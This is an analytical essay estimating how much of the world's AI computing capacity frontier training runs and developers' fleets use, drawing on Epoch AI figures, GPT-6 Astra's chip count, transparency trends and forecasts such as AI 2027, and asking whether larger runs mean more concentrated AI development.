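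Most of OpenAI's spending on training and research computing was already going to work other than final training runs. Press reports of documents shown to investors put its 2024 computing spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research figure being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research at $2 billion and training and research together at $5 billion. It estimated that the final runs for all models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), cost about $500 million, a tenth of that total. If research cost only the reported $1 billion, the share rises to about an eighth. The rest paid for experiments, generating training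 data, unreleased models and basic research.

The figures depend partly on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but other companies show the same pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and training spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy ideas that others have already tested, but only MiniMax fits that expectation. The share would probably be larger at all three companies if it were measured in FLOP instead of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

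A final training run can use only a tenth of a developer's computing for the year and still occupy much of its fleet while it lasts. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily during 2024, it had about 210,000 H100e in July. At the central estimate of 63,000 chips, GPT-4.5 occupied 30% of that fleet for a third of the year, or 10% of the fleet's capacity for the year. At the end of 2025, 30% of OpenAI's fleet would have been about 520,000 H100e, or 3.3% of the world's running stock.

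OpenAI instead put more work into post-training, the stage after pre-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made additional post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the performance that previously required $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

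The saving doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get a better one. Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training was hard to scale up quickly, because it needed many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, especially from Anthropic's stronger coding models. A smaller model would also be cheaper to serve to users, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have trained a large model first and then used it to teach a smaller one.

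OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so comparisons between them are inferences by outsiders. GPT-5's final training run seems to have taken less computation than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably took more. OpenAI's spending supports this second inference, as its projected budget for research and training computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

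Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary. Some estimates had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon rival pre-training compute, and further growth would then require larger runs overall. The shift also makes FLOP a less reliable guide to the number of chips. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves only 5–20% of peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training on the chips they studied, because the model spends much of its time generating answers during reinforcement learning. A run with more reinforcement learning can therefore occupy more of the world's chips than its FLOP total suggests.

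It is also unclear which computation counts as part of a run. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's FLOP total may or may not include the larger model's compute. Including all of it would raise GPT-5's total by an unknown amount.

On the narrow definition, GPT-5's yearly-output share in the spring of 2025 was probably below about 0.4%. It would have reached that level if it had used as much compute as the central estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Other developers' shares were generally small too. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. By the middle of 2025, training such a model took less than 0.1% of what the world's running AI chips could do in a year, under a quarter of GPT-4's share.

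## 2026: estimating the share when developers publish no figures

The leading models of 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 and the latest versions of Grok. Their developers haven't published training compute for any of these models, and there appear to be no public outside estimates. There is a chip count for GPT-6 Astra. For the others, one can only work out an upper limit on the compute used in a single run, based on the size of the largest data centres and of each developer's fleet.

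### GPT-6 Astra's chip count

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter Stratechery that Astra was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to a Chinese report on the interview (卜, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwells and reports that 400,000 more were coming. A GB200, the standard Grace Blackwell, counts as 2.53 H100e, so 100,000 of them equal 253,000 H100e.

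That number matches the capacity of a known site. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) calls the model OpenAI's first from Stargate, the company's data-centre programme. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had a capacity of 250,000 H100e from late December 2025 until late May 2026, when it rose to 510,000.

OpenAI hasn't given the dates of the run. If its midpoint was the end of March 2026, about 20 million H100e were running worldwide at the time.

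- **Capacity share:** 253,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1.3%
- Output of the stock in a year: 20,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 31,536,000 seconds = 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP
- FLOP of the run, if it lasted 100 days at 40% utilisation: 8.7 × 10^26
- **Yearly-output share:** 8.7 × 10^26 ÷ 1.9 × 10^29 = 0.46%

The capacity share is more reliable than the other estimate, which depends on guesses about the run's length and utilisation. It could still be too high or too low. If the run's midpoint was at the end of June, the share would be 1.0%, because the stock had grown to 26 million by then. But "more than 100,000" is only a minimum, and if OpenAI used all of Abilene after its expansion, the share would be 2.0%.

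Brockman's remark also implies that GPT-4.5 used no more than 100,000 GPUs, the top of Epoch AI's range for that run.

Even if OpenAI disclosed the size of Astra and its training data, outsiders might miscalculate its training FLOP. Latent.Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", meaning that data passes through some of the same weights more than once. The usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token assumes a single pass, so it would underestimate the total.

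### Less disclosure than before

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 index used new criteria and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But OpenAI's score also fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

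In the 2024 index, by contrast, several companies disclosed their FLOP and hardware for the first time. AI21 Labs reported 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP that year. It gave no figure in 2025, although it was still among the three highest scorers.

In a December 2026 article on the statistics site Our World in Data, *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) called for AI companies to publish the training compute of their models. Bachler argued that the companies already have this number and could release it at once. The public needs it to tell whether models are improving because of more computation or better methods. Growth in computation depends on chip factories and power plants that take years to build, whereas better methods could arrive much faster.

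Outside estimates are a poor substitute for published figures. Bachler notes that they can be off by a factor of 30 or more, which would turn a share of 1% into anything from 0.03% to 30%. Many models have no estimate at all. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute. Almost every leading model of the past year lacks even a crude estimate.

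A reader of Ritchie's post objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways, but even the twofold difference between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small compared with a factor of 30.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their computing power, and gives figures for Anthropic. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development computing, and research carried out by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure shows how much went to a final training run.

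### What the largest data centre could hold

The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100e. A run using the whole site would have occupied 4.5% of the 33 million H100e running at the end of September if chips take one quarter to come into use, or 5.8% of the capacity running then if they take two.

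An earlier table from Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at only 1.1 million H100e from July, which would be 3.3% of the world's AI computing capacity. Either the site grew over the following months or Epoch AI revised its estimate.

| End of | Largest known site | H100e | Running stock | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.7 million | 3.0% |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 9.3 million | 3.2% |
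| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 16 million | 2.9% |
| June 2026 | New Carlisle | 820,000 (projected) | 26 million | 3.2% |
| September 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1–1.5 million | 33 million | 3.3–4.5% |

Amazon built New Carlisle, in Indiana, for Anthropic. Microsoft and Meta also held the record for short periods between these dates.

The largest site stayed at about 3% of the running stock until mid-2026 because the two grew at similar rates. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's capacity has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, though because of errors in the data the true rate could be anywhere from 2.3× to 5.1×. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the same 3.3× a year for the world's capacity since 2022. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the largest site's share should fall for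 a while.

SpaceXAI probably doesn't use all of Colossus 2 for one run. It rents out part of the site, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor as users. Anthropic is now the only listed user of Colossus 1, where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4. Some of the remaining chips at Colossus 2 presumably run experiments or serve customers. The chips also may not form a single training cluster, even if a network connects all the servers. A run in the spring of 2026 would have had less capacity available, since Colossus 2 had 560,000 H100e in April, about 2.7% of the stock at the time.

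A run could still exceed these limits by using several campuses. Epoch AI describes clusters that span campuses as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below the largest scale. Developers used several clusters to train Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, but these runs don't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's description, because one campus can hold more than one cluster.

The single-site limit is least informative for Google. Its largest site in Epoch AI's data, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100e in mid-2026, a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. But the 14 Google sites running by the end of June had 1.8 million H100e in total, or 7% of the world's running stock. OpenAI could combine larger sites: Abilene and two Microsoft data centres, in Atlanta and Wisconsin, had 1.7 million H100e in total, although OpenAI shares the latter two with Microsoft.

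### What a developer's whole fleet could hold

A developer can't train on more chips than it has, however many sites they are spread over. Epoch AI (2026) estimates the fleets of five American developers, including rented chips and those that serve customers. It gives each uncertain input a range, recalculates the total many times with values drawn from those ranges, and reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results. The estimates for the end of 2025, when about 16 million H100e were running, are:

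| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Share of running stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% |

The estimate for **OpenAI** starts from the company's own statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025. Small adjustments for rounding and reporting errors bring this to 1,950 megawatts. Epoch AI then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year were the same mix that Nvidia sold, with a delay for installation. Leaving out old A100s, the mix at the end of 2025 was 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip:

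(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) watts = 945 H100e per megawatt

At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would power 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's median is slightly lower, presumably because the fleet still contained some A100s, which do less computing per watt. Epoch AI's interval also accounts for a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building loads, in which case the company would have had fewer chips.

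Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much power it has. Epoch AI relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate may be biased, so Epoch AI gives this figure a wider range. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 977 for the Nvidia and Google chips Anthropic uses.

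Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than its power does. It had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025, but its cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's possible explanations include cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year.

For **Google DeepMind** and **Meta Superintelligence Labs**, Epoch AI doesn't use power at all. It estimates how many chips the parent company owns, what fraction is running and what fraction of those the AI laboratory uses:

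- DeepMind: 4.98 million × 69% × 46% = 1.58 million H100e
- Meta: 2.31 million × 74% × 52% = 0.89 million H100e, plus about 0.09 million rented

The last percentage in each line is largely guesswork. Google has disclosed that its cloud business uses about half of its AI computing, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. DeepMind's fraction could be from 32% to 67%. Meta uses its other chips mostly to select the posts and advertisements people see, and it hasn't published the split.

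**SpaceXAI** has the narrowest interval. It has disclosed the types and numbers of chips at both Colossus sites, which together account for most of its estimated fleet. Each site had about 280,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

Part of each fleet has to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Half of OpenAI's fleet is 870,000 H100e, so a run that displaced all other research would have had a capacity share of 5.4%, or 7.3% if only 12 million H100e were running worldwide. DeepMind's limit may have been higher. The newsletter SemiAnalysis estimated that 40% of Google's computing went to DeepMind's training, which would be about 1.4 million H100e, or 8.5% of the stock. The 40% probably includes research as well.

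These fleets have grown a lot since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing costs were nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Anthropic also spends relatively little of its computing budget on customers. It reported in its stock-market filing that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

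The limits based on fleet size for mid-2026 are close to those for 2025, because the world's stock was growing almost as fast as the developers' fleets. If OpenAI's fleet grew 3× a year, it had 3.0 million H100e by the end of June, and half of that was 5.8% of the running stock. If Anthropic's fleet grew 4× a year and two-thirds of it was available for research, that portion was 6.1% of the running stock. These growth rates are for spending, and computing capacity may have grown faster, since a dollar buys more computing each year.

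### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but the company hasn't published how much computing each took. Brockman said a lot of computing went into safety and alignment work. Some of that may have gone to updating the model's weights and some to testing.

If a training run is the computation that produces the final weights, it includes reinforcement learning. The model's attempts at tasks count too, because the training signal comes from them. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself count for the same reason, since they were its only training data.

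Including reinforcement learning raises the yearly-output share but can lower the capacity share. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model for 90 days on 250,000 H100e at 40% utilisation, then runs reinforcement learning for 60 days on 150,000 H100e at 15%. The second stage adds 40% to the chip-time but only 15% to the FLOP, so the yearly-output share rises by 15%. The average number of chips over the whole run falls to 210,000. With 20 million H100e running worldwide, the capacity share drops from 1.25% to 1.05%.

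Reinforcement learning also makes the single-site limit less reliable. Copies of the model can attempt tasks independently and send back only the results, so they don't need the fast connections that pre-training requires. A developer could do much of this work in data centres far from the main cluster.

Synthetic data is harder to classify. When a finished model generates training data for a new one, that computation doesn't change the new model's weights, and several later models may learn from the same data. Any division of the computation among them would be arbitrary. It seems better to leave this computation out of the run and report it separately where an estimate exists. Including it would affect the capacity share only if the developer generated the data during the run.

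Outsiders also can't tell which 2026 releases involved a new pre-training run. If Claude Fable 5.2 started from the weights of Fable 5, for example, the new training run may have been small, even though the finished model depends on all the earlier computation.

### A central guess for 2026

The fleet limit assumes that one run takes all of a developer's research computing, which is unrealistic. Two OpenAI models give some idea of the true fraction. GPT-4.5 occupied about 30% of OpenAI's fleet in mid-2024, by the central estimates. Research and training accounted for about 74% of computing spending that year, so the run took roughly 40% of research and training computing. For GPT-6 Astra, the minimum of 253,000 H100e was about 22% of OpenAI's research computing at the end of March 2026, if half of the fleet was for research.

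A guess of 30% lies between the two. The other assumptions are that OpenAI's fleet grew 3× a year from the end of 2025 and that half of it was still available for research:

- OpenAI's fleet at the end of March 2026: 1.74 million × 3^0.25 = 2.3 million H100e
- Research and training: 2.3 million × 50% = 1.15 million H100e
- Largest run: 1.15 million × 30% = 345,000 H100e
- **Capacity share:** 345,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 1.7%

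This is slightly above the 1.3% calculated from Astra's chip count. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 30% was chosen partly to fit Astra. A reasonable central estimate for the largest run of early 2026 is about 300,000 H100e, or 1.5% of the stock.

The plausible range is about 1% to 3%. The low end uses Astra's minimum chip count and a midpoint at the end of June. The high end assumes that OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5× a year, that the run took 40% of research computing and that chips needed two quarters to come into use. It also allows for a larger run elsewhere. If SpaceXAI had used all of Colossus 2 as it stood in April, its capacity share would have been about 2.7%. For DeepMind, 30% of SemiAnalysis's figure would have been 2.6% of the stock at the end of 2025.

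At 40% utilisation for 100 days, 300,000 H100e would perform 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's estimated total. The run's share of yearly output would be 0.55%, with a range of roughly 0.2% to 2% for runs of 70 to 180 days. If training compute had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, it would have reached 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of March 2026. The central guess is less than half of that, but switching to 8-bit arithmetic would bring it close to that figure with the same chips.

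The central guess for 2026 is lower than Grok 4's capacity share, which was 2.7% assuming xAI used every chip at Colossus. The ranges overlap too much to establish a fall, and the evidence doesn't point to a rise. The 400,000 additional Grace Blackwells could change that. Together with the first 100,000, they would come to about 1.27 million H100e. If OpenAI had all 500,000 running by the end of 2026 and used them for a single run, that run's capacity share would be 3.0%.

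## Whether a larger share means more concentrated AI development

If one run uses a share s of the world's operating chips, at most 1/s runs of that size can happen at once. So a rising share seems to leave room for fewer developers.

A larger share does reduce how many runs of that size the world's chips can support at once, but at recent shares the limit is too high to matter. A share of 2% would allow 50 simultaneous runs, and the central estimate of 1.5% for early 2026 would allow 66. Far fewer developers work at that scale. Kumar and Manning count five models from 2023 that came within about a factor of three of the largest training run to date. The largest that year, Gemini Ultra, had a capacity share of about 1.5%, so the chips then running could have supported 66 runs of its size.

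The limit also applies only to simultaneous runs. If each run lasts 100 days, the chips that could support 66 runs at once could support about 240 in a year. The limit on simultaneous runs would fall to five only if a single run used more than a sixth of the world's chips, about eleven times the share estimated for early 2026.

### A run's share and a developer's share

A developer needs many more chips than its largest run occupies, because it also has to run experiments and serve customers. The two shares are related:

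run's share = developer's share × fraction of the developer's fleet in the run

The last factor can change a lot from year to year, so the run's share and the developer's share can move in opposite directions. The table shows a hypothetical developer in one year and two possible versions of the next.

| | Start | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's running chips (H100e) | 20 million | 50 million | 50 million |
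| Developer's fleet | 2 million | 7.5 million | 4 million |
| Largest run | 400,000 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Fraction of the fleet in the run | 20% | 10% | 37.5% |
| **Developer's share** | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| **Run's share** | 2% | 1.5% | 3% |

In version A, the developer's share of the world's AI computing capacity grows, but it uses most of its new chips to serve customers and run experiments. In version B, its share shrinks, but it puts a larger fraction of its capacity into one run. Judging concentration by the run's share of world capacity would give the wrong answer in both cases.

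OpenAI's recent history looks like version A. In July 2024 it had about 7.5% of the world's running chips, and GPT-4.5's training run used 2.3%. By the end of March 2026 it had about 11.5%, and the largest run used about 1.5%. The 1/s limit, which is the number of runs of that size the world's chips could support at once, rose from 43 to 66, while the number of companies as large as OpenAI they could support fell from 13 to 8. The drop in the run's share is within the margin of error, but the rise in OpenAI's share is better supported because it is based on the company's own power figures.

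Even the limit of eight isn't strict, because a company with less computing capacity can match the largest training runs if it gives up other uses of its chips. xAI had only about 3% of the world's running chips when it trained Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time.

### The largest model share

Kumar and Manning apply the 1/s argument to the largest model share, the largest run's part of a year's training computation for released models. They interpret it as "the degree of concentration in the market of developers" who train at the largest scale. Its value has varied widely:

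| Year | Largest model | Largest model share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet-101 | 78% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% |
| 2022 | Minerva | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 37% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 10% |

Kumar and Manning treat 2018 as an outlier and leave out the AlphaGo models. The figure for 2023 is their total for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, divided by their total for all models, 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP.

For 2025 to 2028 they assume that the share will tend to be lower, because they expect more developers to train at the top scale, as xAI, Inflection and Mistral had begun to do. Their model draws the share at random from between 5% and 50%. For past years, every value in that range is equally likely, so the median is 27.5%. For future years, lower values are more likely, and the median is about 16%. The share affects their main result, the number of models above a given size. In their worked example,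 cutting the largest model's share from 50% to 5% raises the number of models in each size class from 5 to 56.

The falling share is an assumption of the forecast, and the historical values only weakly support it. The share fell from 2020 to 2022, more than doubled in 2023 and fell again in 2024, though the 2024 data were incomplete.

The largest model's share of training compute is also much larger than its share of the world's computing capacity. In mid-2023, chips equivalent to about 1.0 million H100s were running, which could perform 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 30% utilisation. Training all the 2023 models in the database used 1.4% of that. Gemini Ultra accounted for 37% of the training total, or about 0.5% of what the chips could do.

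Models missing from the database are a serious problem for this measure. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had known training compute. Adding the other 26 would lower the largest model share, even though the same developers would have trained the same models.

A more basic difference is that the world's chip stock is a physical limit, whereas the total used to calculate the largest model share is only the amount of training that happened. A new developer can add to that total by using chips that were doing something else. If another company had trained a model as large as Gemini Ultra in 2023, the total would have risen to 1.85 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest model share would have dropped to 27%, without anyone else having to train less. A largest model share of 50% therefore means there was at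 most one other run of that size, though more would have been possible.

The number of models trained with nearly as much compute as the largest is a more direct measure of concentration than the largest run's share of world capacity. Epoch AI counts models that used more than a tenth of the largest run's training compute. The historical median is three a year, and the number has grown about 11% a year since 2010, though the trend is weak. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 such models to 56, with 11 in the middle.

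In these scenarios, larger training runs go with less concentrated AI development. The scenario with three models near the top has the smallest leading cluster, at $30 billion, because disappointing progress leaves only one or two developers willing to keep investing. The scenario with 56 such models has a $1 trillion cluster, because AI is so profitable that many companies can raise money for it. Epoch AI chose these combinations rather than deriving them from data, but they are plausible, since investors optimistic enough to fund a record run may also fund its rivals.

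### The forecast in AI 2027

The compute forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 projected that each of the largest two or three AI companies would use 15–20% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% in March 2025. The leading company's computing power would grow 3.4× a year, because the world's stock would grow 2.25× a year and the company's share of it would grow 1.5×. The reasoning was that revenue would let these companies outbid everyone else, leaving a smaller share for other users.

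The table compares the forecast with shares calculated from Epoch AI's later estimates of each developer's fleet, using 4.9 million H100e running at the end of 2024 and 16 million a year later.

| Developer | End of 2024, as assumed in the forecast | End of 2024, later estimate | End of 2025, later estimate | End of 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 6% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 16% |
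| Anthropic | 4% | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 4% | 5.1% | 6.2% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 2% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 12% |
| **All five** | 21% | 30% | 38% | 65% |

The forecast started too low, mainly because it assumed a stock of 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024. It got the direction of change right for four of the five companies. Anthropic's computing capacity grew 5.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's 4.5-fold, while the running stock grew 3.3-fold. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are too uncertain to show that their shares rose.

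OpenAI is on course for roughly the predicted share. If its share keeps growing about 1.4× a year, it will reach 21% at the end of 2027. Its plans for 2026 are consistent with that growth. A fleet three to four times as large as a year earlier would give it 5.2–7.0 million H100e at the end of 2026, or 12–17% of the running stock. Anthropic may reach its predicted share a year early. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth of Anthropic's computing spending at 4× a year, and if its fleet has grown as fast, it will have about 11% by the end of 2026.

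SpaceXAI is the company that AI 2027 clearly got wrong. AI 2027 predicted that it would use all the chips it owned, but in 2026 SpaceX began renting its chips to competitors. Epoch AI estimates that this left about 1.1 million H100e for its own laboratory in mid-2026, or 4% of the running stock.

AI 2027 also includes a table of future training runs, in which the two kinds of share move apart. The leading company has 14% of the world's computing capacity while it trains one model from April 2026 to March 2027, and 18% while it trains another in late 2027. But the part of its fleet used for training falls from 36% to 20%, because experiments take up more and more of it. Multiplying the two gives 5.0% of the world's capacity for the first model and 3.6% for the second. (These are upper limits for a single run, since they cover all of the company's training.)

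The forecast was less accurate for runs than for companies. It implied that training at the leading company would take up to 3.6% of the world's capacity between July 2025 and February 2026, more than twice the central estimate for the largest run of early 2026. AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that computing power had mostly grown on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess, with very wide uncertainty, was that no run had used more computing power than GPT-4.5's. That conflicts with Epoch AI's listing of Grok 4 as the largest known run.

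AI Futures Project also found a smaller gap between the top American companies than its scenario had predicted. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the lead seemed to be two months at most. So the leading companies took a larger share of the world's chips in 2025 without any one of them pulling away from the others.

### Money, contracts and ownership

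If chip supply doesn't limit the number of frontier developers, cost is the most obvious other limit. A run on 300,000 H100e for 100 days uses 720 million H100e-hours and would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Many large companies could afford that. But final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training computing in 2024. At the same ratio, a developer would need about $14 billion a year for research and training computing, close to what OpenAI spent on all its computing in 2025.

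Few AI companies have that kind of income. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. That growth helps explain why the two companies' shares of the world's chips are rising, but it isn't directly connected to the size of any one run.

Contracts can also move chips between developers quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. According to Epoch AI, Google then agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e. That is slightly more than the minimum OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The price works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than double the estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024. A developer with enough money can therefore get the chips for a record-sized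 run without waiting for a new data centre.

A smaller company, Reflection AI, signed a deal with SpaceX for $150 million a month. At Google's price this would rent about 46,000 H100e, almost six times the capacity OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Renting makes developers dependent on whoever owns the chips, and ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest run's share fluctuated over the same period and did not follow that rise. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. Some of the companies they rent from are also their competitors. For example, Google rents chips to Anthropic that Google's own laboratory then can't use.

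A developer's options also depend on where the chips are. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Europe's publicly known major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. That site had about 3% of the running stock in mid-2026. A European developer that wanted to train on 1.5% of the world's chips without going abroad would therefore need at least half of the capacity in those data centres. It could not use most of the 66 places that the worldwide limit allows, because they depend on chips outside Europe.

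### Pooling several developers' chips

A merger of developers would be the most extreme form of concentration, but it wouldn't necessarily change the largest run's share. The next table uses the fleets of the five developers at the end of 2025, which totaled 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running stock. It assumes that OpenAI's largest run took 13% of its fleet, the fraction implied by the central estimate for early 2026.

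| Arrangement | Largest run's share | Runs of that size that would fit | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate fleets | 1.4% | 70 | 5 |
| Merged, same run | 1.4% | 70 | 1 |
| Merged, run takes 13% of the pool | 5.0% | 20 | 1 |
| Merged, run takes half of the pool | 19% | 5 | 1 |
| Merged, run takes the whole pool | 38% | 2 | 1 |

Merging the five leading developers' fleets would give the largest project 3.5 times as many chips, even if no new chips were made. If the project still used the same fraction of its chips for its largest run, that run's share of the world's AI computing capacity would also rise 3.5 times, to 5.0%. By the 1/s argument, there would still be room for twenty developers, even though the five leading ones had merged into one.

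The most often discussed proposal is a national project in the United States. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that the government pools private computing resources and spends 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, which is about the share spent on the Apollo programme at its peak. They estimate that the project could have 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. Using all of them for 100 days would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's total. Reaching that figure at 40% utilisation requires 8-bit arithmetic.

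Berg and Ho also estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's computing power four- to fivefold, close to the 3.5-fold increase from merging the five fleets. They conclude that this would bring larger runs forward by about a year, which fits the trend of roughly fivefold growth in training compute each year. At that rate, a 3.5-fold increase would bring them forward by about nine months. The gain would happen only once, because no separate fleets would be left to merge.

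A run on 27 million H100e would have a far larger share than any run so far. If the world's running stock keeps growing 2.5× a year from 33 million H100e in September 2026, it will reach about 104 million by the end of 2027, and the run would use 26% of it. But 27 million now looks low for a project that pools most of the chips in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. If that proportion still held in September 2026, about 25 million H100e were already running there.

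A merged fleet would be hard to use for one run. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia chips, DeepMind on Google's TPUs and Anthropic partly on Amazon's Trainium2, so the project would have to make three kinds of hardware work together across many sites or leave much of the fleet out. Power would also be a problem if the run had to happen at one site. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could supply that power by redirecting gas-fired plants already planned for 2027. They are less sure about the time needed for experiments and trial runs, which more chips can't shorten much.

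Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies pool their land, power, capital and supply chains to build new data centres. This would add chips in more countries instead of putting existing ones under a single developer. If training runs stayed the same size, their share of the world's AI computing capacity would fall.

### Spare chips and open-weight models

Concentration could plausibly stay limited, because the five developers use less than half of the world's running chips. Epoch AI thinks the rest probably goes to smaller developers of language models, to people running open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and to other kinds of AI, such as image generation, robotics and recommendation systems. Long-term contracts cover much of this capacity, so newcomers can't simply take it over, but the contracts also slow the largest developers when they try to buy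 it up.

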